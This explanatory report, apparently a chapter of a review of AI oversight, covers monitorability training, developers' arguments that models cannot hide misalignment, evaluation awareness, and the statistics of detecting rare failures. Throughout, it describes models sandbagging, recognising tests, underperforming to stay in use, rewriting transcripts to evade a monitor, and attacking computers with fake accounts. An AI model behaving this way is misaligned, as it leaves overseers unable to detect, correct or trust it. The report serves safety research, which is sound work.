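The customer service figures cover only cases where the product had a defect. In both experiments, the attempt rate and the miss rate both fell, which is the best combination the four-factor formula allows. False alarms in the programming test rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the improvement, because a comparison model that learned only to write as much had just 3.9% of its cheating caught.

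A third experiment produced only a small improvement. The researchers taught a model to keep its reasoning short, which made it less informative, and then retrained it with their method. On science questions like those in its training, the model regained 56% of the lost monitorability and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics it regained 24%. But the loss was small to begin with. An AI judge scored how complete and readable the reasoning was on a scale from 0 to 4, and the science score had dropped from 3.79 to 3.48, so regaining 56% of the loss raised it by less than 0.2.

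The repairs were also incomplete where the damage was severe. The customer service model denied a defect in only 0.7% of cases before it was damaged, but still did so in 24.5% after retraining, so preventing the damage would have been much better than repairing it.

Researchers had deliberately damaged most of these models first, so the results are better evidence about repairing a damaged model than about improving a normal one. Anwar and colleagues also trained an undamaged model with 7 billion weights, which is small by current standards, and tested whether monitors could predict from part of its reasoning whether it would answer a harmful request. Across three sets of requests, one monitor's accuracy rose from 64–68% to 70–75%, where guessing would score 50%. That is a real gain, but such a monitor would still be wrong more than a quarter of the time on most of these tests.

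Nobody has shown that the method works on a model like Astra, or on agents carrying out long tasks. Anwar and colleagues say that further work must establish whether the gains survive more training and deliberate attempts at evasion, especially as models get better at reasoning without writing it down. They found that their training had no meaningful effect on controllability after adjusting for the length of the reasoning. A model that had learned to show its reasoning could therefore be as able as before to leave things out.

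If a model has to write in order to think, its written reasoning is evidence about a limit on its capability. But if it writes because it was trained to, the value of that evidence depends on the model's propensity to keep writing honestly, which is what the monitor is supposed to check. Gemini 4 Argon already shows the difference, since it generally writes out its reasoning but can suppress information when instructed to.

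A trained habit of openness could still be very useful. In nearly all the incidents recorded so far, the models were reckless in pursuit of an assigned task and usually had little reason to hide their methods. Such a habit would help monitors catch that kind of misbehaviour. Many experts AISI interviewed thought that, with enough effort, training for oversight could become central as models lose the need to write down their reasoning. Others doubted that such training would carry over to real use, because a model might learn to look open only during training.

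## Safety tests on models that may be able to mislead them

If a safety test finds no sign of misbehaviour, evaluators can be fairly sure that a model too weak to hide the signs did not misbehave. The same result is weaker evidence about a more capable model that could have hidden them.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both reasoned that if one of their models were working against its developer, it wouldn't be good enough at hiding this to get through months of training, testing and use without leaving signs. They therefore take the absence of signs as good evidence that the model is not working against anyone. This argument from incapacity lets a developer infer something about a model's goals, which are hard to observe, from its limitations, which are easier to measure. The argument gets weaker as models improve.

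### The argument from incapacity

In a pilot report on the state of risk in summer 2025, Anthropic (2025) argued that Claude Opus 4 could not carry out complex sabotage undetected. Its February 2026 report on Opus 4.6 includes a claim headed "Inability to undermine the alignment assessment". Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April with Mythos Preview, develops the argument in more detail.

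The update concerns a model that works inside a powerful organisation, such as Anthropic, and uses its position to make a later catastrophe more likely. It covers six ways this could happen. For example, a model might quietly underperform on safety research, plant flaws in code to help future misaligned models, poison the data those models learn from, or copy itself to outside computers. The update does not cover honest mistakes or misuse by people.

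To cause harm in one of these ways, a model must attempt it and the attempt must succeed. Anthropic assesses the two separately, much as the four-factor formula separates the attempt rate from the miss rate. Its case that Mythos Preview wouldn't make such an attempt runs roughly as follows:

1. A model with a lasting harmful goal would show signs of it somewhere in training, testing or use, unless it hid them.
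2. Mythos Preview can't hide such signs reliably over a huge amount of work.
3. Anthropic looked in enough places to find them.
4. It found bad behaviour, but none that pointed to a goal of this kind.
5. Earlier models, trained in similar ways and even less able to hide, showed no such goal either.

So the model probably doesn't have one.

The two assessments are partly dependent because both rely on the same tests of how well the model can act covertly. Suppose a developer estimates a 1% chance of a serious attempt and a 1% chance that such an attempt succeeds, for a combined chance of 0.01%. If the model is better at hiding than those tests suggest, both estimates are too low. If each should have been 10%, the combined chance is 1%, a hundred times the original estimate.

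### How the premises weaken

A weak model is safe partly because it can't do the work that serious sabotage requires. Anthropic no longer relies on this argument for Mythos Preview. It thinks the model may be capable of every task in its six sabotage scenarios, given enough computing time, no monitoring and the chance to fail and try again. The model also has enough access to perform most of the actions. Anthropic still claims that the model can't do these things covertly and get them right the first time.

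Anthropic's evidence for that claim comes from tests of how well models keep secrets. SHADE-Arena gives a model an ordinary task and a secret one to complete alongside it. When Mythos Preview reasoned at length, it completed the secret task unnoticed about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models. On a similar in-house test, it did about as well as its predecessor. In a third test, an AI investigator tried to extract a password over a long conversation, and no recent model kept it reliably. Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.6, so skill at keeping secrets doesn't always increase with general capability.

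These numbers are low, but Anthropic gives several reasons to be careful with them. None of the tests involves the kind of sabotage the report is about. Each test puts the secret in the model's instructions. The model may let that secret slip more easily than a goal it already had, so the results may understate how well it could hide that kind of goal. Mythos Preview can also probably tell that these are tests, and Anthropic can't rule out that it did badly on purpose. Better prompts didn't help much, and a version trained to comply with harmful requests did slightly worse, so ordinary refusal is an unlikely explanation. But a model that wanted to seem bad at hiding would produce the same results, so testing can't fully settle whether a model can mislead tests.

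The premise that Anthropic looked in enough places depends partly on its monitoring of training. In a test on known examples, the training monitor caught about 90% of the reward hacks often enough for them to be treated as severe. Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of cheating to make the cheating harder for the monitor to detect. The model never got a transcript below the alarm threshold when it had one attempt at each, but it got about 40% below when it could make up to 50 edits and see the monitor's reasoning. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically harsh because it doesn't train its models against the monitor.

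A technical error also let the scoring software read the model's written reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. This may teach a model to keep things out of its reasoning, and Anthropic doesn't know how far this happened. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, so comparing the model with them wouldn't reveal the error's effect.

Anthropic also gives less weight than before to the record of earlier models. Its training process has produced several generations of models with no sign of dangerous goals, but the gap in capability between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview was larger than between previous releases, which makes the earlier models less informative about the new one. Anthropic's researchers have also deliberately trained misaligned models, and found that small changes to the company's normal training process didn't readily produce subtle or coherent misalignment.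 However, they used Claude Sonnet 4 models, which are much weaker than Mythos Preview.

Reasoning from one generation to the next has a further weakness, because each model's clean record is treated as evidence that its successor is safe. If a model has a harmful goal and is the first in the series able to hide one, its record will be as clean as the others and will count in favour of every later model. Anthropic acknowledges that a misaligned model might decide it couldn't risk being caught and do nothing noticeable for many months after release. It considers this very unlikely for models up to Opus 4.6, because it would have expected to see clumsier attempts first.

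Anthropic found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security while developing Mythos Preview. It doesn't think the errors made this model dangerous, but admits that the same level of care would not be enough for stronger future models.

### The argument in August

The August 2026 Risk Report restates the argument as eight claims. It covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2, which was slightly more capable overall. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong that explains this part of the report, says the most important claim is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic defines these as the ability to intentionally undermine the oversight it relies on. Several other claims amount to saying that Anthropic has seen no sign of a problem, and they support the argument only if Anthropic would have noticed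 a problem.

Anthropic classifies misalignment by whether the company knows about it and whether it appears in a wide range of situations or only in certain ones.

| Severe misalignment | Anthropic's assessment | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, in all sorts of situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, in particular situations | Expected harm is low | Likely |

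Safeguards offer the least protection in the middle row, so the case there depends mainly on the model having no such goal. Anthropic gives four arguments that such a goal is "very unlikely". On their own, two of them support "unlikely" and the other two only "somewhat unlikely". Moderate arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent, but these overlap. The clean record of earlier models and a good result in the alignment assessment are both weak evidence unless the models were bad at hiding problems.

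For most of the other cases, Anthropic argues that a model would have to try several times, that many of these tries would happen where monitors could see them, and that staff would notice at least one and act. If each try has the same chance *p* of detection, independently of the others, then over *n* tries

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A monitor that catches 10% of attempts has a 96% chance of catching a model at least once if the model needs 30 attempts. If a more capable model needs only three attempts and the monitor catches 2% of them, that chance falls to 6%. Skill at hiding lowers the chance that the monitor catches each attempt, while general competence lowers the number of attempts the model needs. A model can therefore become much harder to catch even if it gets no better at hiding.

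Anthropic excepts two things from its claim about known misalignment. These are deliberate underperformance, which is inherently hard to detect, and Mythos 5's attacks in AISI's test, because the company had not yet reviewed the transcripts when the report came out. The break-in at Hugging Face had also made Anthropic less confident that ordinary training wouldn't produce the severe misalignment the company had deliberately created in experiments.

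The report acknowledges, among other limitations, that models might have stronger covert capabilities or recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that misalignment confined to particular situations might be harder to find and more harmful than expected. Each of these would undermine a premise of the argument. The guide on LessWrong describes the attempt to formalise the risks as welcome but calls many of the arguments "hand-wavy", because they rest on a best guess or on not having seen the evidence that a failure would leave.

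### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic sums up its assessments in a few words, which have changed over a year.

| Report | Models | Stated risk from misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
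| June 2026 | Mythos 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |

In the first version of the April report, Anthropic stated that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low, and that it had an achievable path to doing so. Three days later, it narrowed the second claim to an achievable path to significant improvement "for at least the alignment failure modes we have identified". The new wording leaves out misalignment that nobody has identified, which is the main worry with a model that can hide it. In June, the summary of the Mythos 5 system card gave the risk as "low", until Anthropic corrected it to "very low" to match the rest of the document.

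In August, Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low". It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. It had not discovered a hidden goal, and it thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had no plan to release Model 2 but wasn't slowing development broadly.

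The incidents are a good reason for more uncertainty because they bear directly on whether Anthropic would have noticed. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress raised an April incident that had gone undetected for about three months, and complained that the company hadn't fully answered whether the three incidents then known were the only ones. There was also a fourth, which had gone unnoticed for even longer. If overseers can miss what a model does for months when it isn't hiding, their failure to find a hiding model is weaker evidence that there isn't one than it seemed. Anthropic's later, much wider search restores some of that evidence's strength.

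Outside reviewers have examined these reports with varying access. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy and other materials for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Opus 4.6. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, METR gave a rating of "Uncertain" for its agreement with the claim that Opus 4.6 can't hide misaligned goals. In October, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the August argument using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Such a review can test whether the argument is coherent but can do little to check whether the evidence behind it is complete.

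### Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. They reasoned that to cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least a basic awareness of its own situation. Tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't have both.

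If a model needs two abilities to cause harm, showing that it lacks one is enough to show that it can't cause that harm. This argument also avoids the harder problem of proving that the model has good goals. Anthropic tries to show that its models wouldn't attempt harm, but much of its evidence depends on their being unable to hide. DeepMind relies on inability alone, so its case is simpler, but it has no other argument for safety once a model passes both kinds of test.

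*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) presents the findings of six reviewers who spent about a day a week on the work for three months. They praise the safety case as unusually explicit about its structure and its dependence on tests, but mainly object that severe harm doesn't require exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. In both cases, a change went through a privileged channel and ordinary controls failed to stop it, even though nobody had hidden anything.

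CrowdStrike is a better example than Knight Capital, whose loss was too small to count as severe harm. The reviewers define that as a loss above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in a single incident. Both incidents were accidents, while DeepMind's case is about deliberate scheming. But a scheming model could do the same thing on purpose, and it would need to get past a reviewer only once. The objection applies less to slow sabotage of safety research, where a model would have to stay hidden for months.

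DeepMind supports its requirement of stealth with the premise that people under normal oversight can't cause severe harm. The reviewers found little support for this premise beyond an analogy with how companies have controlled their employees. They also couldn't tell what DeepMind meant by severe harm, whether the case covered only the model or also the tools around it, and whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It wasn't clear that anyone had used the case to decide whether to deploy the model.

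The reviewers' remaining objection would apply to any argument that a model is safe because it lacks certain abilities. Situational awareness and some of the skills that stealth depends on are useful in a product, so a developer who relies on a model lacking them is also working to add them. The reviewers want such a safety case to state how long it is valid and what observations would invalidate it.

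### When models recognise tests

A model that can detect when it is in a safety test can pass by behaving safely only during the test. This ability, called evaluation awareness, was METR's main concern about the Opus 4.6 assessment.

Anthropic now measures this awareness in its behavioural audits. An AI investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge gives it a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, collects the results:

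| Model | Transcripts in which recognising a test shaped a choice |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

The share rises with each successive model release, with the largest increase at Mythos 5.2. These figures depend on how an AI judge interpreted indirect evidence, so small differences may mean little, but a rise of 11 percentage points between July and November is harder to dismiss.

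cheema complains that Anthropic reports how often awareness shapes a choice but offers little or no estimate of what it changes, either in direction or in size. A model that suspects a test might behave better than it otherwise would, or just write a more careful answer. Without knowing which, a reader can't tell how far to discount Mythos 5.2's audit results. cheema also finds the wording of the system card so confusing that even the prevalence of awareness is unclear.

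Researchers can estimate how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its results by steering, which means strengthening or weakening a pattern in the model's activations while it runs. If they weaken the patterns associated with recognising a test and the model starts to misbehave, awareness was probably improving its results. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, which had shown unspoken awareness of a test in about 29% of transcripts. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the findings, reports that the steered model cooperated more with misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever had set it up. Steering had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation, and the steered model still misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. When Anthropic repeated the experiment on Opus 4.7, the effect on deception and important omissions was slightly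 larger than in previous models, but still modest.

That is fairly reassuring about those two models, to the extent that steering is reliable. Steering may weaken only part of what a model uses to recognise a test, or it may disturb something else. Mythos 5.2 is also a much later model, so an old estimate may be too low if the effect is growing.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, a 2025 study of open-weight models, notes that a model may comply more readily with a harmful request if it thinks it is in a test and nothing real is at stake. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it was attacking real computers. A test could therefore make a model look more dangerous than it would be in ordinary use, or the model could mistake ordinary use for a test and do real damage.

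XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, but disagree about why newer models did better. Anthropic may have trained the newer models better, or those models may have been more aware of being evaluated. Part of the recent improvement in measured behaviour could therefore come from models getting better at recognising tests.

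Evaluation awareness occurs in models from more than one company. When Apollo Research tested Meta's Muse Spark, the model openly stated that it was being tested at the highest rate Apollo had seen. It named Apollo and METR in its reasoning, called scenarios "classic alignment honeypots", and underperformed on purpose to stay in use.

Developers also can't easily train away a model's awareness that it is being tested. In a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research described an experiment in which his team filtered an early stage of training to remove every example that mentioned being in a test. Awareness still rose during the rest of training, even though the run was very small. He expects this to happen by default to anyone who trains modern models with reinforcement learning.

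### How much a clean record is worth

Bayes' rule gives the value of a clean test record. Suppose that, before any tests, the chance that a new model is seriously misaligned is *p*. Let *f* be the chance that a misaligned model would pass anyway, and assume for simplicity that a well-aligned model always passes. Then

chance of misalignment after a pass = (*p* × *f*) ÷ (*p* × *f* + 1 − *p*)

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models, 100 are seriously misaligned and the other 900 all pass a safety test. If each misaligned model has a 5% chance of passing, 5 of them pass, so a model that passes has a 5 in 905 chance of being misaligned, or about 0.6%. If each has an 80% chance of passing, 80 of them pass, and the figure is 80 in 980, or about 8%. A passing record looks identical in both cases, but it lowers the estimated chance of misalignment from the original 10% by a factor of about eighteen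 in the first case and only slightly in the second.

Adding more tests may not help much, because a misaligned model that passes one test by recognising it will probably recognise most of the others too. If a misaligned model passes each test 80% of the time and its chances on different tests are independent, it passes all ten only 11% of the time, and the chance of misalignment after ten passes falls to 1.2%. In the extreme case, where the model passes either all ten tests or none, the chance of misalignment after ten passes stays at 8%, the same as after one pass.

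Anthropic's audit has roughly 2,000 scenarios, and even for Mythos 5.2, awareness of being tested shaped a choice in fewer than half of the transcripts. At the same rate, this awareness would not affect a misaligned model's choices in about 1,140 scenarios. If the model misbehaved in 1% of those, the audit would almost certainly expose it. If it misbehaved in 0.1%, it would have a 32% chance of passing without misbehaving once, and a clean audit would lower the chance of misalignment only from 10% to 3.4%. With no awareness at all, the same model would still have a 14% chance of passing. Detecting a model that waits for rare opportunities therefore depends on how many realistic opportunities the audit contains, as well as whether the model recognises them as tests. The calculation may also overstate the chance of detection, because a model may be best at recognising the most tempting scenarios.

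The prior matters as much as the test. If only 1% of models are misaligned and a misaligned model passes 80% of the time, a model that passes has a 0.8% chance of being misaligned, which is close to the 0.6% that a much better test gives with a 10% prior. Someone who thinks the risk is low may therefore be relying on the test or on a low prior.

Redwood Research has made a related criticism of current alignment assessments. In April, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had no unknown propensities that would increase the risk, reasoning that its assessment would probably have detected coherent misalignment. Redwood questions whether the assessment can be relied on to detect it. It adds that current assessments aren't critical, because even without them, deploying models at the level of Mythos Preview seems unlikely to cause a catastrophe. So on Redwood's view, these models are acceptable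 to deploy mostly because of what people believed before testing them. For a model powerful enough to cause a catastrophe if it were misaligned, the assurance would have to come from the assessment itself.

Anthropic's defence is to combine evidence from the audit, early use by its own staff, monitoring of training, the record of previous models and some inspection of the model's internal activity. It also keeps its main checks out of training. When an audit or a monitor finds a problem, staff build a separate small test to reproduce it, then correct it with training data from another source. They can then use the original check to see whether the correction carries over to situations the model wasn't trained on. Anthropic believes that this process is robust against evaluation awareness and that misalignment has many opportunities to appear.

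Those precautions work well against a model that has learned to pass particular tests, but less well against one that understands what a test is, because it can pass without having seen the questions. Evidence from real use is harder to fake, since a model with a harmful goal can achieve it only by acting in the real world. Anthropic's early use of Mythos Preview, for instance, revealed problems that the audit had missed.

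In its constitution, which describes how it wants Claude to behave, Anthropic asks the model to act the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and to remember that the consequences may be real. cheema calls this property "evaluation invariance". If developers could show that a model had it, it would no longer matter whether the model recognised a test. But they would have to compare how the model behaves when it believes it is being tested with how it behaves when it believes it isn't, and as models get better at recognising tests, it becomes harder to make them believe they aren't in one.

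## What evidence would show whether capability is helping oversight or evasion

Most of the published evidence fits more than one answer to whether greater capability helps oversight or evasion more. To choose between the answers, researchers need measurements for which each answer predicts a different result.

There are three rival hypotheses, all about the miss rate:

- **Oversight gains more.** As models improve, overseers get better faster than evasion does, and the miss rate falls.
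- **Evasion gains more.** The miss rate rises.
- **The answer changes.** One side gains more up to some level of capability, and the other gains more beyond it.

The table shows what each hypothesis predicts. The predictions for the last hypothesis assume that oversight gains more than evasion at first, though the order could be reversed.

| Measured as models improve | Oversight gains more | Evasion gains more | The answer changes |
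|---|---|---|---|
| Misses at a fixed capability gap | Fall | Rise | Fall, then rise |
| Misses when overseer and overseen improve together, as companies actually pair them | Fall, unless the gap widens | Rise, unless the gap narrows | Fall, then rise, perhaps at a different point |
| Share of incidents found late or by outsiders | Falls | Rises | Falls, then rises after a delay |
| Difference in behaviour between recognised and unrecognised tests | Small or shrinking | Growing, with worse behaviour in unrecognised tests | Small, then growing |
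| Misbehaviour recorded in tests | Can fall | Can fall | Can fall throughout |

The third row is easy to misread. *Suspicious Minds* (Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents attacked the software service RubyGems in May 2026 and that independent researchers discovered the attack months later. More cases like this could mean that agents are getting better at going unnoticed, or that outsiders started looking harder after the Hugging Face break-in. Recent incidents also seem to be discovered faster than they really are, because in early December the list can include only those October incidents that were found within about two months.

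### Why fewer recorded failures can't settle it

Suppose a model makes 100 harmful attempts in testing and overseers catch 90 of them. When they test its successor, they catch only 45. If the successor behaves better and overseers still miss 10% of attempts, it made 50 attempts and they missed 5. If it behaves no better but hides more, it made 100 attempts and they missed 55. The number of caught attempts alone can't show which of these happened.

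Like the monitoring figures for Mythos 5.1, the recorded figure combines the attempt rate and the miss rate, so more tests of the same kind wouldn't separate the two. Researchers have to measure one of the rates on its own and check that the attempt rate in tests resembles the attempt rate in actual use.

### Changing one thing at a time

One design uses the series of models mentioned earlier, which differ only in size or in the amount of computing used to train them. If a fixed overseer misses more of the larger models' misbehaviour, safety training can't explain the difference, because it was the same for every model.

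A series of models trained the same way at different sizes needs several runs at each size, because results can vary by chance. Identical training may also affect a larger model differently, for instance if only that model is capable enough to exploit a faulty score. And the results may not apply to commercial models.

Varying one training factor at a time, as OpenAI did in its November study of unwritten reasoning, shows which part of training is responsible, but it can overlook effects that appear only when factors are combined. For example, better pretraining might let a model plan without writing anything down, and a certain kind of reinforcement learning might teach it to cheat. Each change alone could keep the miss rate low, while the two together produce cheating that doesn't show up in the reasoning. With five factors that are each present or absent, changing one at a time takes six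 training runs, including the starting point, while testing every combination takes 32.

### Crossing overseers with overseen models

In the MIT oversight games, models of different capability played against one another in both roles. The same design would work with realistic tasks and current models. Here is an invented example with three generations of models, where each figure is the share of misbehaviour that the overseer misses.

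| | Overseen model 1 | Overseen model 2 | Overseen model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer 1 | 20% | 35% | 55% |
| Overseer 2 | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Overseer 3 | 5% | 12% | 30% |

A company's miss rate can fall even while evasion is gaining on oversight. Suppose it used overseer 1 to watch model 2 last year and uses overseer 3 to watch model 3 this year, and its miss rate fell from 35% to 30%. The rate fell only because the overseer is now from the same generation as the model, rather than one generation behind. Comparisons that hold this gap fixed show that evasion gained more than oversight in the latest generation. With the overseer one generation behind, the miss rate rose from 35% to 40%. With both in the same generation, it was 20% for the first two generations and 30% for the third.

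A grid like this separates improvement in the overseer from improvement in the overseen model, which a single pairing can't do. It needs only about 350 attempts per cell to distinguish a 30% miss rate from a 40% one at the usual standards of statistical confidence.

The grid doesn't show whether models would misbehave in the same way without instructions. It can also make capability hard to distinguish from shared mistakes, though including models from several companies would help. Researchers would still have to decide which skill to rank the models by.

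### Planting known faults

An overseer's reports don't show how much it missed. Researchers can estimate this by planting faults, such as a flaw in a program or a bad tendency in a model, and counting how many the overseer finds. If it finds 150 of 200, its miss rate on planted faults is 25%. If it also finds 30 real faults and misses real faults at the same rate, there were about 40 real faults and it missed about 10.

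This controls for the unknown number of attempts, so it can show whether a model is behaving better or hiding its misbehaviour better. In December 2025, AISI reported a similar auditing game that evaluated ten methods for detecting sandbagging.

When researchers test an overseer with planted faults, the result depends on whether those faults are as hard to find as real ones. Taylor and colleagues note that problems are usually much harder to catch when the model itself is unaware of them, as with an isolated backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. An overseer could therefore look good or bad depending on the mix of faults the researchers chose. A monitor's measured miss rate also depends heavily on how skilfully it is tested.

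Researchers need to test an overseer on clean examples as well as faulty ones, because an overseer that flags everything would have a perfect catch rate. Kaur (2026) illustrates this in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. (Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail.) Suppose a procedure provokes harmful behaviour in 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it finds nothing, the odds that the model is dangerous fall ninefold. If the procedure instead provokes harmful behaviour in 85% of acceptable models, finding nothing lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Kaur also warns that a procedure's success on a model with a known problem overstates how well it would work on a model that recognises the test.

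### Comparing tests with real use

A test with many trials can still be a poor guide to real use. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 queries from real users. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This difference is partly by design, since ordinary users seldom attack a model, and there is no large public collection of real attacks to compare with. Still, a model's lack of failures on those prompts puts no limit on its failure rate in ordinary use unless one assumes that the two rates are linked.

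Developers could replay real tasks as tests and compare the rate of misbehaviour in the replays with the rate in the originals. Because the tasks are the same, a large difference would suggest that the model acts differently when tested. The difference could also arise because overseers catch less misbehaviour in real use, or because the replays lack something that mattered in the originals.

The comparison also has to count the same events on both sides. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites a study of web agents that managed code repositories and online shops under a written safety policy. The agents broke the policy in nearly 40% of the tasks they completed successfully. A test that scored only success would have missed those violations.

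Comparing recognised with unrecognised tests has a similar problem, because the most tempting tests may also be the easiest to recognise. Researchers could reduce it by writing a more realistic and a less realistic version of each scenario and assigning the versions at random, as long as the model still fails to recognise some of them.

### How many trials rare failures need

If a model misbehaves at a rate *p*, and trials are independent, the chance of seeing nothing in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

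(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

By the rule of three, if no event occurs in *n* trials, the rate is below about 3 ÷ *n* with 95% confidence. The rule has long been used in medicine, where safety claims often rest on seeing no side effects in a trial (*Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, 2026).

In Kaur's example, 520 prompts without a harmful answer put the rate of harmful answers below 0.57%. Getting none in 2,000 prompts would put it below about 0.15%, which still allows up to 1,500 incidents in a million tasks. To show that something happens less than once in a million tasks, a developer would need about three million trials without an incident.

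Comparing two models is harder. To detect a real difference 80% of the time, while wrongly reporting one only 5% of the time when there is none, each model needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

trials, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. Telling 1% from 0.5% takes about 4,670 trials per model. Telling 0.1% from 0.05% takes about 47,000, even though the better model is again twice as good. At that size, one would expect about 47 incidents from the worse model and 24 from the better one. With only 2,000 trials each, one would expect two incidents and one, a difference that could easily be luck.

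Real tests usually need more trials, because their trials aren't independent. Developers often write many variants of the same scenario, and a model that handles one variant well will probably handle the others well too. With 25 variants per scenario and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, Kaur's standard correction multiplies the number of trials needed by 3.4, from 47,000 to about 160,000.

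Kaur doesn't dismiss small tests, which can help distinguish between relatively high failure rates. If a model fails either 1% or 0.5% of the time, 520 clean trials multiply the odds of the lower rate by about 14. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result multiplies the odds by only 1.3, and a model that fails 0.1% of the time would have a 59% chance of passing all 520 trials.

Testers need fewer trials if each one is more informative. In Kaur's illustration, a single run of the procedure that succeeds on 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts at the 0.1% level. A run is one tester's complete attempt, which may involve a hundred related prompts. Counting those prompts as independent trials would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

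Another way is to measure near misses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each query would produce a harmful output, even if it hadn't produced one yet. They took the ten riskiest queries in a small test, fitted a line to how the risk grows with the number of queries, and extended the line. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of the worst query among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

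A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it could warn a developer before release. The method assumes that queries after release come from the same source as queries in the test, so it doesn't protect against a model that behaves differently when tested.

### Why earlier data can't reveal a turning point

Jones and colleagues extrapolate from fewer queries to more with the same model. Extrapolating from weaker models to stronger ones is much less reliable, because a factor that had little or no effect in the weaker models may matter in the stronger ones.

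Suppose the miss rate falls by two percentage points with each level of capability. In another case, better concealment adds to the miss rate, starting at 0.001 percentage points and growing tenfold with each level.

| Capability level | Steady fall | With growing concealment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| 3 | 16.0% | 16.1% |
| 4 | 14.0% | 15.0% |
| 5 | 12.0% | 22.0% |

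A developer with data up to level 3 would see the miss rate fall in both cases. Distinguishing 16.0% from 16.1% would take about two million trials per model, and the developer would also have to know what the rate would have been without concealment. At level 5, the difference is ten percentage points.

If the change begins suddenly above level 3, the two cases are identical up to that level, like the two risk curves in the earlier table, so data about existing models can't favour either.

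Knowing the cause of a change would give some warning. If misses depend on how much a model can plan without writing its reasoning down, researchers can track that ability and estimate when it will be enough for a given scheme. But such abilities can grow faster than expected, as Astra's unwritten reasoning did. Developers therefore have to test each new model again, preferably while its access is still narrow, and keep the steps between models small enough that a bad result is survivable.

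### What researchers want developers to disclose

Companies hold most of the data that could answer this question. Taylor and colleagues ask them to track and report changes in the properties that oversight relies on. Many of these properties are not routinely measured, and AISI warns that some loss of oversight could therefore go unnoticed. *Flying blind into the AI age* (Osborne and Barez, 2026) also describes an urgent need for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI.

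The most specific request comes from Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They scored 21 possible disclosures for usefulness and practicality, and recommend five:

- access for qualified outsiders to a model's raw written reasoning, and to relevant details of its design;
- a score from 0 to 4 for how easily a person can follow the reasoning;
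- results from several tests of whether the reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer;
- the share of harmful behaviour that gets past the monitoring system;
- how much better a monitor does when it can read the reasoning than when it sees only actions.

As of mid-October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each published some of this. Together they had published all five, but no company had done so alone. They use different tests and set-ups, so outsiders can't easily compare their results. Companies also have reasons to keep raw reasoning private, because competitors could train their own models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information. Davies and Bearman therefore limit access to qualified outsiders.

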